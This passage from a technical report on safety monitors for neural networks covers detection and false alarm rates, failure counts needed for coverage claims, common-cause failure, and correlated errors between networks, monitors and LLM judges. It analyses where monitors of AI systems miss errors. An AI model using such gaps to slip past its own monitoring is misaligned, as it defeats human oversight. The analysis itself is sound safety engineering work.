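| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 16% | 22% | 16% | 18% |
| Strong noise | 82% | 100% | 100% | 6% | 46% |

The input monitor caught every error on images with strong noise because it rejected every image. Its two rates are nearly equal in each row. It detects many of the altered conditions but can't distinguish wrong outputs from correct ones within a condition. It also misses some harmful conditions. Medium frosted blur almost doubled the network's error rate, yet the monitor caught a smaller share of errors there than on unaltered images.

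Rejecting every image is sensible under strong noise, where four in five outputs were wrong, but harder to justify in strong fog, where the network was still right on 71% of the images. Dario and colleagues argue that the lost availability is acceptable because such conditions are rare. But rare conditions also contribute few of the errors. If one image in a hundred has strong noise and the rest are unaltered, the input monitor's overall coverage rises from 20% to only about 23%, even though it catches every error on the noisy images.

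The feature monitor had the opposite problem. Under strong noise it rejected 46% of the correct outputs and 6% of the wrong ones, so its rejected outputs were more likely to be correct than its accepted ones. This is likely because the monitor reads the values behind each box the network draws. If noise hides the runway completely, the network may draw no box, and the monitor has nothing to check. Strong brightness raised the monitor's detection rate to 34%, perhaps because the network still drew boxes but based them on unusual values.

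### Detection rates in other studies

A detection rate means little without the false alarm rate at the same threshold. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, report both for a monitor of CenterPoint, a network that finds road users in lidar scans. They count a scan as an error if the network misses at least one road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide ahead of the car. The network made such an error in 918 of 6,019 test scans. The monitor summarises the network's internal values over four scans, and a small second network estimates the chance of a miss.

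| Errors caught | False alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 24% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 76% |
| 99% | over 91% |

The monitor could reach the machinery standard's band for high coverage only by rejecting nearly everything, so Yatbaz and colleagues recommend it as one of several signals rather than as an alarm by itself. The monitor still did much better than the network's own confidence scores, which did worse than chance. Scans with errors tended to contain more objects, so at least one object in them usually got a high confidence score. When the network misses an object, there may also be no detection whose confidence a monitor could check.

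A monitor for surgical robots achieved much better figures. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, trained it on successful demonstrations of tasks such as picking up a needle. The monitor learns how the camera view should change after each series of commands, scores how implausible the actual view is, and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. The threshold is the highest score from 19 successful runs. With a camera on the robot's wrist, the monitor caught 306 of 320 failures (95.6%) and raised a false alarm in 2 of 80 successful runs (2.5%).

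*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) reports a similar result for a monitor that tracks objects over time. The monitor caught 29 of 31 failures and raised no false alarms in 100 normal scenarios. In one case, it detected that a nearby pedestrian had vanished from the network's output without leaving the area.

| Study | Unit | Failures tested | Failures caught | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
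| Dario and colleagues, all three monitors | Image | 447 | 48% | 39% |
| Yatbaz and colleagues, one possible threshold | Lidar scan | 918 | 80% | 50% |
| Huang and colleagues, wrist camera | Whole run | 320 | 95.6% | 2.5% |
| *Taming Silent Failures* | Scenario | 31 | 93.5% | 0% |

The detection rates in this table don't show that the last two monitors are better, because the test conditions differed. A surgical robot repeats one task in one workspace, so successful runs look much alike and a failure stands out. Runway images and street scenes vary far more, even when the network is right. A whole run also gives a monitor many chances to catch a failure. Huang and colleagues counted an alarm as a detection if it came at any time between the start of the failure and the end of the run. The average delay was 0.98 seconds, which may or may not be soon enough to protect a patient.

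The researchers had also caused most of the surgical failures on purpose, for instance by opening the gripper or covering the view with simulated blood. The wrist camera monitor caught 98.7% of these 230 failures but only 87.8% of the 90 that occurred naturally. The fixed camera monitor caught 56.5% of the induced failures and 20% of the natural ones, so testing it only on induced failures would have overestimated its coverage of natural ones almost threefold.

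### Results that need conversion

Some published percentages measure how well a network performs on the inputs its monitor accepts, which is not diagnostic coverage. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) describes a monitor for a network that finds people in photographs. The monitor compares the network's internal values with those of DINO, a large general-purpose vision model, and rejects images where the two disagree. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the network found 84.5% of the people in the accepted images, compared with 64.3% in all images.

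The 84.5% detection rate covers only the accepted images, as in selective classification, but it gives a lower limit for diagnostic coverage. The network missed 35.7% of people overall and 15.5% of those in accepted images. If the accepted images had contained everyone, undetected misses would have fallen from 35.7% to 15.5% of people, a reduction of 57%. They contained fewer people, so the monitor must have caught at least 57% of the misses.

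Three out-of-distribution detectors in the same test barely helped. The network found about 65% of the people in the images they accepted. Zimmermann and colleagues point out that the comparison is uneven, because their monitor learned from labelled failures and the detectors did not. Their monitor was much less effective on unfamiliar kinds of image, such as sketches and tattoos, where the network found 34.2% of the people in accepted images, compared with 29.1% without a monitor. The paper's conclusion nevertheless gives a figure of 85% for both familiar and unfamiliar images.

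Other studies leave out the false alarm rate. *LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) predicts errors of object detectors in driving images and reports that its method missed between 3% and 21% of the frames with errors, depending on the detector and dataset. The AUROC in the test with the 3% miss rate was only 0.716, so the method was worse at separating frames with errors from other frames than the 3% suggests.

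The detection rate of 96.9% and the AUROC of 0.716 together set a minimum for the missing false alarm rate, *f*. The ROC curve never falls, so the area under it is at least 0.969 × (1 − *f*). For the area to be 0.716, *f* must be at least 26%. If the curve has the usual bowed shape, *f* is more than 50%.

The same trade-off applies to monitors of language models. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) tests a detector of hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. With the false alarm rate limited to 30%, the detector caught 66%, 69% and 88% of hallucinations on three sets of questions. If one answer in ten were a hallucination and the false alarm rate were the full 30%, about a fifth to a quarter of the detector's alarms would be correct.

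### How many failures a claim needs

To claim a certain coverage, engineers need to test a monitor on enough failures that a perfect result is unlikely to be luck. If the true coverage is *p* and the failures are independent, the chance of catching all *n* of them is *pⁿ*. A monitor with 90% coverage has a 4.7% chance of catching 29 failures out of 29, so if a monitor catches all 29, engineers can claim at least 90% coverage with 95% confidence. To claim at least 99% coverage with the same confidence, they need a monitor to catch 299 failures out of 299.

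Every miss raises the requirement. These are the numbers of failures needed at 95% confidence for the lower edges of the machinery standard's three bands:

| Coverage claimed | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 60% (low) | 6 | 10 | 14 |
| At least 90% (medium) | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| At least 99% (high) | 299 | 473 | 628 |

*Taming Silent Failures* reports 29 detections out of 31 failures, a rate of 93.5%, which would be medium coverage. With two misses, however, a test needs 61 failures to support a claim of 90%. The 31 failures in this test support a claim of only about 81%, which is in the low band.

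For the retrained network in the earlier radar example, engineers would have to drive about 12 million kilometres to collect 299 failures. The 447 errors in the runway study provide less evidence than 447 independent errors would, because they come from only 79 runways and images of the same runway are alike.

The calculation is also valid only if failures occur in the same proportions in the test as in operation. Huang and colleagues tested 20 types of failure with 10 or 20 runs each, so the proportions reflect their test plan, not how often each type occurs in operation. Their monitor detected 13 of 20 failures in which the robot misaligned a ring with a post, and 293 of the other 300. If misalignment made up half of all failures in operation, coverage would be about 81% instead of 95.6%.

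Ferreira and colleagues recommend testing a monitor on every threat that the safety analysis identifies, because it may detect errors better under some threats than others. Engineers can then weight the results by how often each type of failure occurs in operation, but they need enough examples of each important type of failure, and new ones after retraining the network.

### False alarms per hour

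A false alarm rate of 0.1% at ten frames a second, as in the earlier example, means 36 false alarms an hour. If the network failed dangerously once in a thousand hours, the monitor would raise 36,000 false alarms for each such failure.

None of the image and lidar monitors above comes close to 0.1%. At the same frame rate, the 5% in Zimmermann and colleagues' test would mean up to 1,800 false alarms an hour. The lidar monitor would raise about 7,300 an hour at the threshold where it catches half the errors, and the three runway monitors together would raise about 11,200. The surgical monitor's 2.5% applies to whole runs, so it means one unnecessary interruption in 40 successful runs.

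These hourly figures count rejected frames, and consecutive frames are similar, so one interruption can account for many of them. If each false alarm lasted 12 frames, 36 rejected frames would be three interruptions. The similarity also limits the benefit of waiting for several suspicious frames in a row, because whatever made one frame look suspicious, such as a reflection, is probably still there in the next. A monitor with a false alarm rate of 0.1% would almost never reject five correct frames in a row if frames were independent, but their similarity makes such runs more likely.

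In Guerin and colleagues' pedestrian simulation, the monitor rejected only about 9% of the correct frames, but it reduced availability by 80% because each run ended as soon as the car stopped.

Showing that false alarms are rare also takes a lot of data, although correct outputs are easier to collect than failures. Huang and colleagues saw two false alarms in 80 successful runs, which is compatible with a true rate of almost 9%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, engineers need about 3,000 independent correct outputs without a false alarm. To show with the same confidence that a monitor raises fewer than one false alarm per thousand hours of driving, they need about 3,000 hours without one.

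## Common-cause failure and the limits of independence

Measuring coverage takes hundreds of failures. Coverage can instead be calculated from the separate failure rates of the network and its monitor if their failures are independent, meaning that a failure of the network makes a failure of the monitor neither more nor less likely. In that case, the two rates can be multiplied, so if each fails on one input in a thousand, there will be an average of one undetected failure in a million inputs.

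Common-cause failures violate independence, as when low sun shines into a camera that the network and the monitor share. So do cascades, in which one channel's failure causes the other's. For example, a network stuck in a loop might use up the processor time that the monitor needs. A separate processor for the monitor would prevent this cascade but not the failure caused by low sun, which a radar would help with.

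The shared cause can also be a mistaken idea. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, describe an Airbus A340 that lost two of its four engines over Europe in February 2005 because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the fuel, and the one that seemed healthier was in charge, but a fault kept its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored fuel levels, but the warning system ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. The designers had misjudged what makes a fuel computer healthy, and this one mistake disabled both the pumping and the warning.

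### The beta factor

For hardware, engineers often describe common-cause failures with a single number, the beta factor β, which is the share of a channel's failures that also affect the other channel. If each of two similar channels fails with probability *p*, then

P(both fail) ≈ β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

With *p* at one in a thousand and β at 5%, the shared part is 50 in a million and the independent part is about 0.9 in a million. The shared part is about 55 times as large, so it accounts for almost all of the pair's failure probability. Reducing β from 5% to 1% helps about as much as making both channels five times as reliable.

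The beta factor also limits diagnostic coverage. If 5% of a network's failures come from causes that disable the monitor too, coverage cannot exceed 95%.

Engineers usually estimate β by scoring a design on features such as physical separation and the use of different technologies. A single value of β may be adequate for causes like overheating or a power surge. It is less suitable for a neural network that processes camera images and its monitor, which may share almost no failures on a clear day but most failures in glare.

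### Why separate designs fail together

Two identical units offer some protection against wear but none against a design mistake, because both contain it. In the 1970s, computer scientists therefore proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams each write their own version of a program and the system takes a majority vote on the outputs. They hoped that teams who never communicated would produce programs that failed independently.

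Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, provided a mathematical reason to doubt this. Their model gives every input *x* a difficulty θ(*x*), the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on it. If the teams work independently, two programs both fail on a particular input with probability θ(*x*)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

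where E is the average over inputs, weighted by how often each occurs, and Var is the variance. The variance is zero only if all inputs are equally difficult. Otherwise the programs fail together more often than independence predicts, because the failure of one program suggests that the input is a difficult one.

Suppose programs fail on one input in a thousand on average. If every input is equally difficult, two programs fail together on one input in a million. If instead every program fails on exactly the same thousandth of the inputs, they fail together on one input in a thousand, and adding the second program prevents no failures.

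Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that teams develop by different methods, A and B. An input can then be hard for one method and easy for the other:

P(both fail) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if inputs that are difficult for A also tend to be difficult for B. For a network and its monitor, θA is the probability that the network fails on an input, and θB is the probability that the monitor would miss that failure. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) shows that the formula also holds for a single pair of programs, where every θ is 0 or 1. It therefore applies to a single trained network and its monitor as well as to averages over many possible designs.

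Dividing by the network's failure rate and subtracting from 1 gives the coverage:

DC = 1 − E[θB] − Cov(θA, θB) / E[θA]

An engineer who tests the monitor separately measures only E[θB], the average miss rate. The last term is the cost of shared difficulty.

Testing can increase the overlap between a network's faults and its monitor's. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each program more reliable but may also make the programs less diverse. For instance, if engineers use the same recordings to correct a network and its monitor, both may keep the faults that those recordings don't reveal.

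### An example with easy and hard inputs

Suppose 99% of a car's camera images are easy and 1% are hard, perhaps because of glare. Suppose also that, within each group, the network's failures and the monitor's misses are independent.

| | Easy images | Hard images | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of images | 99% | 1% | 100% |
| Network fails | 0.1% | 50% | 0.599% |
| Monitor would miss the failure | 1% | 60% | 1.59% |
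| Network fails and monitor misses it | 0.001% | 30% | 0.301% |

Multiplying the two averages, 0.599% and 1.59%, predicts an undetected failure on 0.0095% of images. The true figure is 0.301%, about 32 times as high. The actual coverage is about 50%, compared with the 98% suggested by the monitor's average miss rate. The hard images are 1% of the total but produce 83% of the network's failures, and the monitor misses most of those failures.

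Improving the monitor on easy images would barely raise coverage. Cutting its miss rate there from 1% to 0.1% of failures would raise its average detection rate to 99.3% but leave coverage at 50%. Cutting its miss rate on hard images from 60% to 30% would raise coverage to 75%.

Coverage cannot be calculated from the network's and monitor's failure rates on hard images alone. Engineers also have to count how often both fail on the same image. The 50% of hard images on which the network fails could all be among the 60% that defeat the monitor, or the two groups could overlap on as little as 10% of hard images. Coverage could therefore be anywhere from 16% to 83%, even if the network and monitor fail independently on easy images.

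### When the covariance is negative

Two channels can also fail together less often than independent channels would, if each works well in the conditions where the other works poorly. Suppose half of a car's images are taken at night, and its camera network fails on 2% of night images but only 0.1% of daytime ones. An infrared monitor might miss 2% of the failures at night, when pedestrians are much warmer than the street, and 20% on hot days, when they are not.

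The average failure rates are 1.05% for the network and 11% for the monitor, so if their failures were independent, 0.12% of images would have undetected failures. The actual figure is 0.03%, because the monitor works best when the network fails most. Coverage is 97%, compared with the 89% calculated from the monitor's average failure rate.

Littlewood and colleagues report that Miller and Littlewood found a negative covariance in one experiment, though it used deliberately inserted errors and was rather contrived. They see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. They also point out that a very different but unreliable second channel can be worse than a similar one that rarely fails.

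### The Knight and Leveson experiment

The best-known test of independence is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked 27 students at two American universities to write the same program without discussing it. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to be admitted to the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

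Most versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two versions failed together, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if failures were independent. Eight versions failed together on two inputs.

Some pairs failed together far more often than these totals suggest. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from California, failed on all of them. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one. Although version 20 was correct on 99.9% of all inputs, it would have provided zero coverage as a backup for version 8.

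About half of the 45 faults involved two or more versions. One task was to check whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at the middle point is 180 degrees or the angle at an end point is zero. More than one student forgot one of these cases. This made one version fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, all of which were among the 231. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong results in borderline cases, but this shared mistake made versions fail together on only eight inputs.

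According to Littlewood and colleagues, systems that took a majority vote among three versions were still about ten times as reliable, on average, as single versions. However, some of these systems were less reliable than some single versions, so the average is not a safe basis for a claim about a particular system.

### Critics and repetitions

Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the programs were small and the development process was casual. They argued that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also reported that identical faults were rare in their own study of six flight control programs.

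In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the other study had counted identical faults but had not tested whether failures were independent. Different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, so a count of identical faults can't show whether failures are independent. A later NASA study with 20 programs, in which one of the critics took part, also rejected independence. Nobody had shown that a stricter process would make failures independent, though the critics were right that a program of a few hundred lines is a narrow test. Knight and Leveson had said themselves that their result might not extend to other applications.

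Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same task to AI coding agents. They used 69 combinations of agent software, language model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the admission test. On a million inputs, at least two programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Many programs made the same geometric mistake, using the circle through three points where the task required the smallest circle containing them.

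Ron and colleagues also tested every possible group of three programs with majority voting. The average number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst group only 419 times, so voting was very effective against mistakes that only one program made. But the groups that failed at all averaged about 416 failures, close to that maximum. This suggests that nearly all the remaining failures came from one shared mistake, which voting can't correct when two of the three programs contain it.

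Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar pattern in programs that 12 language models wrote for 224 problems. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have given, and only 24% when all five came from the same model. Failures overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as those of the maximum allowed size, as the difficulty models would predict.

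Engineers could try to show that their own two channels fail independently, but this becomes impractical for very reliable systems. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for such systems. If two channels each fail on one input in 100,000, independence predicts one joint failure in ten billion inputs. Showing with 95% confidence that joint failures are no more common than this would take about 30 billion inputs without a joint failure.

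### A channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which engineers may multiply probabilities. Their example is the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, where either of two channels can shut down the reactor. Channel A runs about 100,000 lines of software and will presumably fail at some point. Channel B is hard-wired and much simpler, so it may be perfect, meaning that no design fault will ever make it fail. Engineers can estimate the probability *p*B that B is imperfect.

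The argument has four steps:

1. The system fails only if A and B both fail on the same input.
2. B can fail only if it is imperfect, so the probability of system failure is at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
3. Whether B is imperfect does not depend on which input arrives, so a failure of A on the current input says nothing about it.
4. The probability of system failure is therefore at most *p*A × *p*B, where *p*A is the probability that A fails on a random input.

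The third step doesn't work with two fallible channels, because whether B fails depends on the input, and a failure of A suggests that the input is difficult. The new argument avoids this problem by assuming that an imperfect B fails whenever A does and so adds no protection.

*p*A is the probability that A fails on a given occasion, and *p*B is the probability that B is imperfect. If *p*A is one in a thousand and *p*B is one in a hundred, their product is one in 100,000. That figure averages over a 99% chance that B always works and a 1% chance that the system fails as often as A does. In a fleet of cars with identical monitors, either all the monitors would be perfect or none would be.

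Engineers' estimates of *p*A and *p*B may also be linked. If A fails in testing because its developers misunderstood the requirements, engineers have reason to doubt B too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term *C* for causes common to both channels, and suggest one in 100,000 as a cautious value. In the example, this doubles the probability of system failure to about two in 100,000. Improving the channels could not reduce it below one in 100,000.

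Littlewood and Rushby apply the same reasoning to a monitor that watches another channel:

rate of undetected failures ≤ *M* + *F*A × *P*B

*F*A is the failure rate of the monitored channel, *P*B is the probability that the monitor is imperfect, and *M* is the rate of undetected failures due to shared parts such as sensors. If a network fails once in a thousand hours and *P*B is one in a thousand, the product of *F*A and *P*B is one undetected failure in a million hours. But if 1% of the network's failures come from sensor problems that also prevent the monitor from detecting the failure, *M* is one in 100,000 hours, ten times that product.

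### When the monitor relies on perception

This argument does not help a learned monitor. Littlewood and Rushby point out that a single failure in testing disproves a claim of perfection. If a monitor has missed even one failure it should have caught, *P*B is 1 and the formula gives no reduction in the network's failure rate. The monitor may still be useful, but engineers have to measure its coverage.

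A braking-distance rule like the one in a Simplex architecture is a better candidate. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) recommends this kind of design, in which machine learning may process the sensor data but is not part of the monitor's rules. This keeps the rules verifiable, but they still depend on a fallible sensor.

Littlewood and Rushby anticipated the difficulty. A monitor responds to a measured property, such as a short distance reading, which is only a sign of the danger itself. How well the two match varies from one situation to the next, so it is "measured as reliability, not perfection". The monitor therefore consists of a rule that may be perfect and a perception system that is certainly fallible, and only the rule permits multiplication:

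P(undetected failure) ≤ P(network fails and monitor's perception is wrong) + P(network fails) × P(rule is imperfect)

The first term still includes the covariance. Suppose that all the monitor's misses in the example with easy and hard images come from its perception, and that its rule has a one in a thousand chance of being imperfect. The first term is then 0.301% and the second is 0.0006%, so verifying the rule more thoroughly would make almost no difference.

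*Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) gives a condition for extending the claim of perfection to the monitor's perception of the world. A monitor that receives only sensor readings is sound if it accepts a reading only when every situation that could produce it is acceptable. Suppose a lidar gets no echo from a pedestrian in very dark clothing, so its reading is the same as for an empty road. A sound monitor would then have to brake on every empty road. To avoid this, engineers would need another sensor that distinguishes the two situations, or evidence that such pedestrians never appear in the operating domain.

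A monitor can also work exactly as specified and still cause harm. In May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls when the aircraft rolled faster than 40 degrees per second. A monitor treated roll rates that high as physically implausible and therefore as a sign of faulty data. Its alarm triggered a reset that temporarily blanked the pilots' instrument displays during the recovery.

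Littlewood and Rushby recommend monitoring properties that follow directly from the safety requirements and are easy to measure. In the A340, a monitor of how fuel was distributed among the tanks could have raised an alarm early in the flight, probably with few false alarms. In a car, a speed limiter that reads the wheel sensors could plausibly be nearly perfect, and it shares little with the camera. However, it can't detect a missed pedestrian, and any monitor that can needs some form of perception.

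## Evidence that models and their monitors fail together

A monitor may misperceive the same scenes as the network it checks, and researchers can measure how often this happens. Most measurements compare two networks that do the same task, because it is easy to run both on the same labelled inputs and count the errors they share. The second network acts as a simple monitor that raises an alarm whenever the two disagree.

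### How one cause reaches both channels

The most obvious reason a model and its monitor might fail together is that they share a sensor. In *Ten Architectures, One Error*, Faghih, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026) trained ten kinds of classifier, from a random forest to a transformer, to identify land cover in an aerial image of farmland. All ten got the same 1,156 of 39,191 test pixels wrong across five training runs. If their errors had been independent, there would have been fewer than one such pixel, even with each classifier wrong on a third of the pixels. In one run, 83% of the wrong labels on the pixels every classifier got wrong came from mistaking one particular class for another. Faghih and colleagues conclude that the recorded light doesn't separate the two classes. However, the classifiers also learned from the same few thousand labelled pixels, so the sensor may not be the only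 cause.

A monitor that reads the network's internal features has the same gaps as those features. For example, in the earlier experiment with cats and dogs, these gaps left the detector barely able to flag a dog as unfamiliar.

Training data and its labels can give two separate networks the same weakness. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) found that ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet, was better at recognising nature, while a version of CLIP, trained on data collected very differently, was better at recognising man-made objects. A monitor trained on ImageNet would probably share ResNet-50's weakness. Similarly, if annotators left out people in wheelchairs, a model and a monitor trained on those labels would both learn to ignore them.

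Two models may also descend from one base model. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared a Llama 3.2 model that processes images and text with a related text-only Llama 3.1 model. The two models chose the same wrong answer on 97% of the multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Models from different developers can also make the same errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 chose the same wrong answer on more than 99.8% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between them.

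Two teams that share no code or data can still make the same mistake if they work from the same flawed requirement. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a software module that assumes Celsius in a system that assumes Fahrenheit. If a requirement omitted the unit, the driving network and an ice monitor could both read 25 °F (about −4 °C) as 25 °C, and neither would allow for ice.

Finally, a model and its monitor can fail together because they share a computer. Nesti and colleagues ran their pendulum's network and monitor on separate operating systems but on the same chip, so a loss of power to that chip would stop both. Deliberately crafted inputs can also affect both the network and the monitor.

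### Agreement beyond chance

Two accurate networks agree on most inputs even if their errors are unrelated, because both are usually right. On a yes-or-no task, two networks that are each 90% accurate would both be right on 81% of inputs by chance and both wrong on 1%, so they would agree on 82%. If they agree on 93%, many more of their errors must coincide.

| | Independent errors | Agreement on 93% of inputs |
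|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81% | 86.5% |
| Both wrong | 1% | 6.5% |
| One right, one wrong | 18% | 7% |
| Share of the first network's errors exposed | 90% | 35% |
| False alarm rate | 10% | 3.9% |

The first network is wrong on 10% of inputs, and the second disagrees with it on 35% of those inputs. Shared errors also reduce false alarms, because the second network is wrong less often when the first is right. A low false alarm rate in this kind of monitor may therefore be a sign that it misses errors both networks make.

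Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measure this overlap with Cohen's kappa, a statistic from studies of agreement between people:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here the networks agree when both are right or both are wrong. κ is 0 when they agree as often as independent networks would, and 1 when they always succeed and fail together. In the example, κ is (0.93 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.61. If both networks have accuracy *a* on a yes-or-no task, the share of errors exposed is *a*(1 − κ), which again gives 35%.

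That shortcut doesn't work if the accuracies differ. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) discusses how κ depends on them. Suppose a network that is wrong on 5% of inputs has a monitor that is wrong on 10%, including every input the network gets wrong. They agree on 95% of inputs and would agree on 86% by chance, so κ is 0.64. This is barely higher than in the first example, but the monitor detects none of the network's errors.

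κ has another weakness when there are more than two possible answers. It counts two different wrong answers as agreement, even though a monitor that compared them would raise an alarm. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces CAPA, a measure for multiple-choice questions. CAPA has the same form as κ but replaces observed agreement with the probability that the two models would choose the same option if each picked its answer at random according to its own probabilities. This also takes confidence into account, which matters because two models that give an option 49% and 51% are nearly identical even when their top answers differ.

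### Image classifiers

Image classifiers share far more errors than they would by chance. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared 66 ImageNet classifiers in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* and found that, on average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been 62%.

The classifiers' average accuracy was 75.6%. If two networks with that accuracy agree 85% of the time, the second is right on only about 31% of the first one's errors, compared with 76% if their errors were independent. When both are wrong, they may still give different labels, so an alarm based on disagreement could catch somewhat more than 31% of the first one's errors.

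A different architecture does not necessarily help. Geirhos and colleagues tested 16 networks on line drawings, silhouettes and other altered images. The highest κ between two networks was 0.793, for DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which have 121 and 18 layers and connect their layers differently.

People's errors were much less like the networks'. On images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, κ was 0.331 between two people but only 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50. A human monitor's errors on such images would be almost independent of the network's, but the person may react too late, as in Tempe. *LAION-C* (2025) reports values of 0.15 to 0.45 between people and more recent vision models. It used different images, so the higher values don't prove that networks have become more like people.

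### Language models that give the same wrong answer

Kim and colleagues measured how often two language models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models and more options per question, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a higher figure of 87% for 15 models.

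These percentages cover only the cases in which both models are wrong, so they are not miss rates for a monitor. If the second model is wrong on half of the first one's errors and repeats the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, disagreement exposes 70% of the errors. If it repeats the answer in 87% of them, disagreement exposes about 57%.

Better models tend to make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy even when measured by CAPA, which corrects for accurate models agreeing on correct answers. Question difficulty explained little of the trend, which was stronger in models trained to follow instructions.

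Kim and colleagues found the same trend and compared it with the effect of a shared developer. On the smaller leaderboard, a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy was associated with about 5.5 percentage points more agreement on wrong answers, while a shared developer was associated with only 2.2 points more. On the larger leaderboard, a shared developer was associated with 6.6 points more agreement, and a shared architecture with a further 7.6. Using a different developer's model as a monitor is therefore reasonable, but the benefit may be small.

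Shared errors also distort the results when one model grades another. In Goel and colleagues' test, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. When multiple-choice versions of the questions were scored against an answer key, the small Qwen model got 41% and the Llama model 51%. All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own, and the effect remained after controlling for accuracy.

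### How much a panel of models is worth

Adding more models helps less than their number suggests. If *k* models have an average error correlation of *φ*, they provide about as much information as

n = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

independent ones. However many models engineers add, n can never exceed 1/*φ*.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested ten models on judging which of two responses is better. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models for rough numerical estimates.

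| Test | Number of models | Error correlation | Worth in independent models | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | about 0.21 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error* | 30 (calculated) | 0.59 | 1.65 | 1.7 |

All nine of Kohli's models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. A monitor that treats unanimous agreement as proof of safety would miss all of these errors.

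The models mostly failed on items that people do not find hard. Kohli measured difficulty by how much 100 human annotators disagreed about each item, and this explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent models. On the items that all nine models got wrong, about half of the errors were wrongly reported contradictions. Perhaps the models use a broader definition of "contradiction" than the annotators did. If so, the wording of the task is partly responsible for the shared errors.

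Faulty answer keys can make shared errors look more common than they are, because two models that both give the true answer are both marked wrong. *Shared Item-Level Error* checked for this by auditing its answer key. The audit flagged 5.5% of the items, but removing them changed the models' average error per item by only 5.3%, so a faulty key was not the main reason for the shared errors.

A panel of models can be useful for raising alarms even if its majority vote is less accurate than its best member. In the test on Colombian law, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, so another model had the correct answer for at least 83% of the best model's errors. An alarm triggered by any disagreement would catch all of those errors, but it would also sound whenever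 the best model was right and a weaker one was wrong.

### Reading internal values instead of answers

Two models may give the same wrong answer for different internal reasons, so a monitor that reads their internal values might find errors that can't be detected from their answers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested this in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* with 15 language models that judged whether claims were true. They also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal values to predict whether a claim is true.

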